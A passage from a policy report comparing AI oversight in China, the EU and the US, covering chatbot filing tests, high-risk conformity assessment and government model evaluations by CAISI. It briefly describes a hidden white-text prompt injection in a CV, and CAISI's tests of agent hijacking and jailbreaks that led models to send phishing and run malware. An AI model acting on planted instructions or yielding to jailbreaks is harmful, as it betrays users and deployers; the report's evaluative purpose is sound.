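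The company writes its own test questions. It can meet the minimum for "harm to the national image" with 50 easy questions or 50 difficult ones, so two companies that both report 94% may have taken very different tests. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to tune the model, but does not require the company to keep those questions out of the final test. A model can learn the answers to familiar questions and still fail on new ones.

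A high average score can also hide complete failure on a particular risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with 50 questions contributes about 25 to a draw of 1,000. A model could fail all of the roughly 100 questions on subversion, separatism, terrorism and ethnic hatred and still score 90% by passing the rest. Officials with a test account would surely notice that. They might not notice a model that failed all ten or so questions on invasion of privacy, which would lower its score by only one percentage point. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this, but neither text sets one for the content test.

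The tests also weight all failures equally, so a joke about older workers counts against the model as much as an answer that encourages self-harm.

The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the score doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 million questions a day and one in a thousand is as provocative as those in the bank. At a 10% failure rate, the model would produce about 1,000 unacceptable answers a day before filtering, or one in every 10,000 answers. The number could be far higher if users learn a trick that gets around the model's training. A test of prepared questions can't measure that risk unless the company includes such tricks.

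The score also does not show that the answers are true. GB/T 45654-2025 requires companies to take technical measures to improve accuracy, and reviewers check that those measures exist, but companies do not have to reach a general accuracy score. The 31 risks include "false and harmful information" and, for sensitive services, gross inaccuracy, which covers content that conflicts with scientific knowledge or with "mainstream perception". An accurate answer to a political question could therefore fail, while an evasive answer could pass.

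### Extra checks for companions and on-device models

A bank of separate questions is especially unsuited to testing a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, because each message may be harmless while the user grows more dependent over several months. Rules in force since 15 July 2026 add duties for human-like interaction services, which imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools unless they also do this, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *China Implements Measures on Human-Like AI Interaction Services* (2026).

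*New Rules on Human-Like AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Guo, 2026) lists the forbidden conduct, which includes producing the usual banned political content, flattering users excessively, encouraging emotional dependence and manipulating people into unreasonable decisions. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

Zhang and Cai (2026) report in *Human-Like, but No Substitute for People* that a provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office if it has at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and in some other circumstances. The service must be able to warn users about excessive dependence and remind them that they are talking to a machine, for instance with a pop-up message when a user shows signs of dependence.

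The user thresholds focus assessments on the services that could harm the most people. But a new companion app can reach tens of thousands of users before its user count triggers an assessment, although its provider may still need to file. These assessments are at an early stage, and the CAC's September and October filings included only one companion service.

When a model runs on a phone, the provider can't monitor conversations from its own servers. The 2025 standard requires such a model to have its own keyword filter and keep safety logs, which the system must be able to upload when the phone is online or export from the device. In July, the newspaper that published Zhang and Cai's article listed Apple Intelligence among seven on-device models for phones that had completed filing.

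Under China's labelling rules, providers must also put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Hogue-Spears reports in *China's AI rules decide launch dates. Europe's will too* that app stores check for compliance when they list an AI app. Correct labelling is one of the conditions for passing the output tests in GB/T 45654-2025. Readers can learn from a label where a picture or text came from, which is useful even when the content is harmless, but the label is not evidence that the model is safe.

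### How Chinese models answer political questions

The tests give companies a reason to change their models' answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused roughly a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%.

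Users who are refused an answer at least know that something is missing. They get no such sign from a short, confident answer that is false, and a test that counts refusals won't detect it.

Some of this behaviour is in the models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models in 2025. It found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. DeepSeek's website filter can't have caused this, because CAISI didn't use the website. CAISI belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, but its finding agrees with Pan and Xu's.

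Neither comparison isolates the effect of filing. Chinese websites were heavily censored long before 2023, so training data taken from them contains less about forbidden subjects. Companies would also avoid these subjects without any test, because other laws already make them responsible for what they publish. Differences would be much easier to attribute to the rules in an experiment that compared the same model just before and just after its developer prepared it for filing, or a version for the Chinese public with one that the company sells only abroad.

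The refusal rate of about a third in Pan and Xu's test is far above the standard's 5% limit, probably because the two tests use different questions. Pan and Xu chose politically sensitive ones, whereas a company can fill its bank of questions that the model must answer with ones about how the National People's Congress works or which dynasty built a palace. It can put the difficult questions in the other bank, where refusal is the correct answer.

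### Real evidence, mostly about content

Researchers disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence, and Bit Wise contrasts two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description better fits the Guangzhou procedure for public chatbots, because a company gets no filing number until two levels of government have approved its model.

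Testing before release lets Chinese regulators compare a company's claims with the behaviour of the actual product, including an unfiltered version, while they can still keep it off the market. Their Western counterparts mostly lack this ability, and officials in the EU and California depend much more on what developers tell them. Bit Wise suggests that the same procedure could become a powerful way to control the risks of future frontier models.

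The objection is that the government built this procedure largely to control speech. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* concludes that controlling information is the government's top priority, and that providers have lighter duties before launch for other risks. The question banks support this. "Harm to the national image" gets at least 50 test questions and 200 blocked keywords, while harm to a user's physical or mental health gets 20 questions and has no keyword minimum. CSET's note on TC260-003 similarly distinguishes risks that other countries also recognise from those specific to China's censored internet.

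The censorship objection is valid for the political categories, where a high score is evidence that a company can make its model follow the official line. Users who want honest information about Chinese politics should take such a score as a warning. The objection is weaker against the tests for discrimination, privacy and dangerous medical advice, which many people outside China would welcome. It also isn't an argument against early government access in itself, since a government concerned about biological weapons could use the same unfiltered access to test whether a model helps with making them.

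Secrecy weakens the case for the Chinese system, even by its own aims. The CAC publishes neither its questions nor the models' scores, and there is no public record of companies that gave up on filing. Users see only a chatbot's filing number. Officials may be learning a great deal about privacy and health risks from their test accounts, or they may stop testing once the political answers are satisfactory.

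## Approval of AI systems for high-stakes uses

Chinese officials test a public chatbot without knowing what each user will do with it, whereas the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems depend on the use. A company can build a football-results app on a language model without any of the evidence described below, but it needs extensive documentation to sell a tool that uses the same model to rank job applicants. For most high-risk uses, no official reviews that documentation before the sale, and the requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

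### Which uses count as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, lists the stand-alone high-risk uses. In employment, it covers tools that target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates or help decide promotions and dismissals. In education, it covers admissions, grading and software that monitors exams for cheating. In policing, it covers lie detectors and tools that assess the reliability of evidence or a person's likelihood of offending. The list also includes credit scoring (but not fraud detection), biometric identification, asylum decisions, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

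A provider can still conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs into one format. The provider must write down its reasons, show them to national authorities on request and register the system. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due in February 2026 but were still a draft in June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox.

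AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment under its own law and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The language model in the infusion pump from the first section is high-risk if it suggests the dose, because a bad suggestion endangers the patient, but a feature that only orders more tubing is not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, made this distinction explicit by excluding AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

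The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, it must specify where other product laws protect people well enough that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited.

### The provider's duties

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It must remove what risks it can through design, add safeguards for the rest, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and in most cases the provider makes that judgment. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand,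 so that it cannot choose them to fit the results.

Under Article 10, the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases and correct them. That can require sensitive data, since checking whether a credit model treats ethnic minorities fairly requires knowing which applicants belong to one. A new Article 4a allows providers to use such data where strictly necessary, if they restrict access to it and delete it after correcting the bias.

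The technical file (Article 11) explains the design choices, where the data came from and how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. It also includes test reports signed and dated by the responsible staff. Small companies can use a simplified form, but all providers must keep the file for ten years. The system must also log events automatically (Article 12), and the provider and the deployer must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Without logs, an applicant who complains two months after a rejection might never learn what the system did.

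Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to give deployers usable instructions, including the system's accuracy and the circumstances that reduce it. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand the output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also design for "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. The Act doesn't specify how much time an overseer needs, so a recruiter with five seconds for each application may be able to override the system but have too little time to assess its output properly.

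Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robust systems keep working despite errors and odd inputs. The cybersecurity duty covers attacks specific to AI, such as planting misleading examples in the training data. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also prevent feedback loops. For instance, if a policing tool sends more patrols to one district, they will record more crime there, and the tool may then learn to send even more.

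Article 17 requires providers to support all of this with a quality management system, a set of written procedures that determine who does each task and who is accountable for it. The procedures cover design, testing, data, suppliers, incidents and changes to the product. A small provider can have simpler procedures than a large one, but its product has to meet the same requirements.

### Conformity assessment, the declaration and the CE mark

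For hiring, credit, education and most police tools, the provider follows a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical file shows compliance, and that it designed and monitors the product as the file describes. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which names the system and the standards applied and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. It adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software. Finally, the provider registers itself and the system in an EU database.

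Assessment by a notified body is much more demanding. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the quality management system and the technical file separately. It can require more tests and, where relevant, full access to the training and test data. Certificates last up to four years for stand-alone systems and five for products, and the body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

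Biometric systems are the only stand-alone AI systems that may need assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets their providers choose internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body, only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's "common specifications". If the relevant standards don't exist, a notified body must take part.

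| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening, credit scoring, exam grading, most police tools | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards fully applied | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards missing or partly applied | A notified body; for police, immigration and asylum use, the market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
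| Safety component of a medical device or lift | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a machine | Whoever the machinery law requires | New AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

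Police forces face less public scrutiny than other users because providers register law enforcement tools in a closed part of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life, police can start using a system that hasn't been through conformity assessment, as long as they request authorisation during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

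There may also be too few qualified assessors. The Omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under product laws assess the AI in those products if regulators have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new list of codes sorts assessors by technology as well as by product. Generative AI has its own code, and AI agents come under "emerging" technologies. Sorting by technology is sensible because an organisation with long experience of testing machinery may know nothing about language models.

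### Standards and the postponed dates

A provider can't test for "appropriate" accuracy until someone decides what to measure. A standard can specify the metric, the size and make-up of the test set, how to report uncertainty, and which groups need separate results. It probably can't set one pass mark for every system, because an error rate of 5% might be tolerable in a tool that sorts CVs but unacceptable in one that sets drug doses. A general standard is more likely to prescribe how a provider chooses and defends its pass mark.

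The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act and, if it fits, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A standard has no legal effect until it is listed, at which point it creates a presumption of conformity.

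*EN 18286*, on quality management, is the first standard published in support of the EU AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as the date of its adoption and 14 October as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption that its product is accurate.

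The other standards are behind. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government list, shows 35 AI standards still in development. In May 2026, three important ones reached the enquiry stage, in which national members comment on a draft.

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
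| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent for enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent for enquiry on 28 May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |

The CEN-CENELEC drafts are *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The cybersecurity draft offers objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves a given security goal, which gives an idea of what the finished set should do.

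To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided that a draft standard that does well at enquiry can skip the formal vote (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, so providers may have to work from a first edition with known faults.

These delays are a major reason the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for AI in products. The new dates apply even if the standards are not ready. EN 18286 took legal effect three months after adoption. If the logging standard comes out on time and takes effect as quickly, providers will have about three months to apply it before the duties begin. The Commission can write common specifications if a standard is late or inadequate. It must also give companies other help. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists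 forthcoming guidelines on fitting the AI duties into existing product procedures.

The postponement gives companies a reason to launch early, because the exemption for systems already on the market covers every unit of the same type and model once the provider has lawfully sold one. A lift manufacturer that does not change its design could stay exempt for years. Software companies change their products much more often, so most will lose the exemption sooner.

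### A CV-screening system from classification to registration

Suppose a small company in Lyon builds a tool that reads job applications and recommends a shortlist. The tool runs on the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, which the company rents through a programming interface. The first customers are a supermarket chain and a city council.

The company's hiring tool is clearly high-risk under the EU AI Act, because Annex III lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications". The company can't use the exemption for minor tasks, because the tool predicts how well each applicant would do the job, which is profiling under EU data protection law.

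The company then lists what could go wrong. The tool might give lower scores to people with career breaks, most of whom are women. An employer might reject everyone below a cutoff score without reading their applications. Applicants might hide an instruction in white text that tells the model to rank them first. The company can build defences against all three, such as a screen that makes recruiters open a sample of rejected applications.

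Before testing the tool, the evaluator sets two thresholds. The tool must shortlist at least 90% of qualified applicants, and its shortlisting rates for qualified men and qualified women must be within three percentage points of each other. The evaluator then tests the tool on 2,000 old applications. Experienced recruiters had judged 800 of these applicants to be qualified, 400 men and 400 women.

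| | Qualified | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 372 | 93% |
| Women | 400 | 348 | 87% |
| All | 800 | 720 | 90% |

The tool meets the first threshold but fails the second. The margin of error on the six-point gap is about four points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from two to ten points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and the company has to find the cause. Suppose it stops the tool from counting career breaks, tests it on new applications and measures a gap of two points. If the test is the same size, the true gap could still be as large as six points. To reduce the margin of error to one point, the company would need almost 7,000 qualified applicants in each group.

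The Act does not require a company to test 7,000 people or to limit the gap to three points. A competitor could test 100 people, allow a gap of eight points and call the result appropriate. An authority might object later, but it would have no agreed numbers to cite unless a good accuracy standard set them.

The data must also suit the place where employers will use the tool. A provider that trains and tests its system on data from the relevant setting is presumed to have met that particular duty. French applications would support sales to the city council, but would provide little evidence of how the tool handles Polish CVs.

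Once the results are good enough, the company writes them into the technical file and the instructions, carries out its internal control, signs the declaration, adds a digital CE mark and registers the tool. It can then start selling the tool without an outside review.

As deployers, both customers must assign competent people to oversee the tool, tell applicants that they are using it, and keep any logs they control. Because the council is a public body, it must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The supermarket chain doesn't have to, but a bank that scores borrowers would. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

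### American rules that attach to the use

US law has no general category of high-risk AI, so the rules depend on the industry and the state.

Among US rules, those for medical devices come closest to the European model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI devices before sale, mostly through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk go through "De Novo" review, and the riskiest need full premarket approval. An infusion pump normally goes through 510(k), but if its new language model raises different kinds of safety questions from those of older pumps, the manufacturer cannot show equivalence and needs another route. The FDA does not review certain tools that advise clinicians and let them check the basis for the advice, because Congress excluded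 these tools.

Software changes far more often than medical hardware such as pumps, and since 2022 the FDA has had explicit power to approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the planned changes, explains how the company will test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. If the retrained version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another submission. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails those tests, or a change that makes the program look for a different disease.

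US banking supervisors examine the bank that uses a model, not the company that built it. Their 2011 guidance asked banks to validate their models, keep an inventory of them, and have each one critically reviewed by competent people who had not built it. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance with a shorter version, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing quickly. A bank that uses an ordinary statistical model to score credit therefore has more guidance than one that uses a language model to read loan applications, although the second bank probably needs it more. Both must still operate soundly and give rejected applicants specific reasons.

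Colorado's 2024 act, once the American law most like the EU's, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use the tool, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review.

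Under this version, the Lyon company could sell its tool in Colorado without measuring how its results differ between men and women. A woman rejected by the tool could ask for a person to review the decision, which she may value more than a CE mark. But she is unlikely to find out that the tool rejects women more often, because one decision can't show a pattern. Older discrimination law still applies, and bias audits in hiring are a separate matter.

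China reviews medical AI much as it reviews other medical devices, and this review is separate from the filing process for chatbots. Diagnostic software based on immature algorithms generally falls into the highest risk class, and devices in that class need approval from the National Medical Products Administration. Major algorithm updates require a change to the device's registration.

### When the model underneath changes

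Product-safety law works best when the product stays the same, as when a manufacturer tests one pump and then makes thousands more to the same design. The Lyon company's tool, however, depends on a model that another company can replace overnight. The Lyon company has also never seen the model's training data.

Replacing a model can change which applicants are shortlisted even if the declared accuracy stays the same. If the old and new models are each 90% accurate, each makes the wrong decision for 100 out of 1,000 applicants. Those mistakes may fall on different people, so up to 200 applicants could get a different result. If most of the newly rejected applicants were over 50, the accuracy figure would not show it.

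The EU requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. A system that learns in use may change within limits set in advance without a new assessment. A company that uses a supplier's model will find it hard to describe the next model in advance, because it may not exist yet. The company can instead plan the test, running each new version on a fixed set of applications and switching only if the results stay within stated limits for each group. This resembles the FDA's change plans, but the FDA expects manufacturers to describe specific changes, and replacing the whole model might be too broad to qualify.

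Such a plan works only if the company can refuse an update. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, but they eventually retire that version. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids this problem but must handle security and maintenance itself.

Hidden faults are harder to deal with. If a fault affects one application in 10,000, a test on 2,000 applications has about an 82% chance of missing it. Knowing how the developer trained the model might help the company decide where to look, but the developer's documentation leaves out most of this information. Even a notified body, which has the right to see training data, can't get this information from a manufacturer that doesn't have it.

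The Omnibus tries to improve the flow of information to providers of high-risk systems. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. If someone turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one, its original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn the system into a high-risk one. Breaking either duty can lead to a fine. These rules should help, but a company with 12 employees still has little bargaining power against one of the world's largest developers.

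The rules also favour developers that build their own tools. If the model's developer sold a CV screener itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the screener and could compare their files. The Lyon company's tool comes under a national authority, which has much less information about the model.

Defenders of the product approach can reply that manufacturers have long used parts they didn't make. A carmaker can sell a car once tests show that the brakes work, without inspecting the mine that its steel came from. This reasoning holds fairly well for a CV screener with one narrow job, because a few thousand realistic tests show how it treats most applicants. It holds less well for rare faults and deliberate attacks, because steel of a given grade behaves predictably and language models have no comparable grades.

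The approach is weakest when nobody has built a product for the task. A manager at the supermarket chain could paste 50 applications into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best five. The chain may then have become the provider of a high-risk system, with every duty from Article 9 onwards, because it changed the chatbot's purpose. It would have no technical file or test results, and no authority would know about the system, because a manager who thinks they are only asking a chatbot for help would not register it.

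## Testing of models by governments

Almost all the evidence described so far comes from the company that built the model or product. Officials can also test a model themselves and ask questions that the developer didn't think of or preferred to avoid. Chinese officials test public chatbots this way during filing. The US government tests models by agreement with their developers, and the European Commission has been able to demand access since August 2026.

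### What each kind of access shows

Suppose officials want to know whether the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections could break into a company's network. If they ask it to try through an ordinary account and it refuses, they learn how the product responds to customers, but not whether the model has the skill. If it does, anyone who gets around the refusals could use that skill.

Officials can measure a model's capabilities by testing a version with fewer safeguards. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, does this, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Testing the public version as well is better still. If the version with fewer safeguards completes 60 of 100 intrusion tasks and the public one completes five, nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards, and officials should spend their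 remaining time trying to bypass them.

If officials have the weights, they can run the model on their own computers. At two bytes per parameter, this model takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. The developer then can't see the questions, which matters if they are classified, and can't switch to another version halfway through. Officials can also retrain the model to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The drawback is that someone could steal the officials' copy.

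Only the developer's internal records can show how a model behaved during training, which bad results the developer left out of its report, and whether customers are getting the version that officials tested.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

No federal law requires developers to give CAISI their models, so the centre relies on agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The original agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for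 public reporting of the tests and did not include other leading developers.

The second gap narrowed in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that cover testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CAISI concentrates on national security risks and can test in classified environments. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that CAISI can turn to for expertise it lacks, with specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies.

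CAISI does all this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now acting director. The government has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

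CAISI may also be losing some of its independence from politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs.

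### Two evaluations of DeepSeek's models

CAISI's most informative public reports concern Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without needing permission. The first, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The most striking results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, apart from the political answers discussed earlier, concern security.

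CAISI tested how vulnerable agents were to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions, for instance in an email the agent will read, to divert it from its task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, or wording a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it. With one common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

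A company choosing a model for an agent could use these figures directly. But the government that produced them was also promoting American AI, and the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates" when he announced the results.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. It kept two of the benchmarks from developers as far as possible. One, PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language. The other is a mostly private set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The table shows six of CAISI's nine results.

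| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Selected by CAISI from a university's platform | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Not public | 78% | 60% | 44% |
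| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Not public | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 is close to the American models on the public tests and far behind them on the private ones. It looked about as capable as models released two months before it on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score that DeepSeek reported, to rule out a mistake in how it had set up the model.

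This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained its model on the public tests. The company may have reported the benchmarks that suited V4, or the private tests may depend more on skills that V4 lacks. The weak hacking score somewhat supports the last explanation, because those tasks came from an existing platform.

To get a single figure for each model, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

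p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The eight-month gap depends on the choice of tests and on CAISI's decision to give all five fields equal weight. In mathematics, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three benchmarks. Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. CAISI says its SWE-Bench results tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and the amount of text it allows a model to process. It also capped the amount of text in the hacking tests. A fixed cap is fair when comparing models, but an attacker who let the same model process more text might get better results.

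CAISI found V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found the reverse for an earlier DeepSeek model. The V4 result is some evidence that CAISI will publish results that American companies don't like. But it has since stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

NIST is still building tests that use data developers haven't seen. In July it launched a platform that will grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

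### Executive Order 14409

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gives the leading role to the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Section 3 requires the NSA and the Treasury and Homeland Security departments to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. NIST is only consulted on the benchmark, though Reuters reports that CAISI plays a part in the resulting framework.

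The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other officials. The state laws define "frontier models" differently, by training compute. They don't cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but the NSA could designate it if it were good enough at hacking.

A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development. If the NSA designates the model, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks. The developer and officials choose these partners together. Early access lets the partners use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before its public release. The arrangement has to protect the developer's intellectual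 property and guard against insider threats.

Thirty days include about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only five days.

Under Section 3, the order also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore release a model without notifying the government. If the NSA discovers on day 29 that a model can disable a power grid, the order gives it no power to delay the release. The government may have other ways to intervene. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which probably makes the scheme feel less voluntary to other developers.

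The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking wouldn't be reviewed. The agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets, and the order doesn't specify the resources for benchmarking. Officials may ask participating developers about architecture, training data and red-team results.

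### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework that sets out how developers take part. On 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was finished. It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials planned to discuss the framework with industry on 4 August, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News).

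*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so three of the companies whose models the government may test know more about the rules than the public does. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't released the text on 10 September, more than a month later.

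Nearly everything known about the framework therefore comes from the order that called for it. The public does not know how officials run the tests, how much of the 30 days they use or what they do when a model performs alarmingly well. Under a separate voluntary accord, six companies have agreed to hire private evaluators by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

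### The European Commission's power to evaluate

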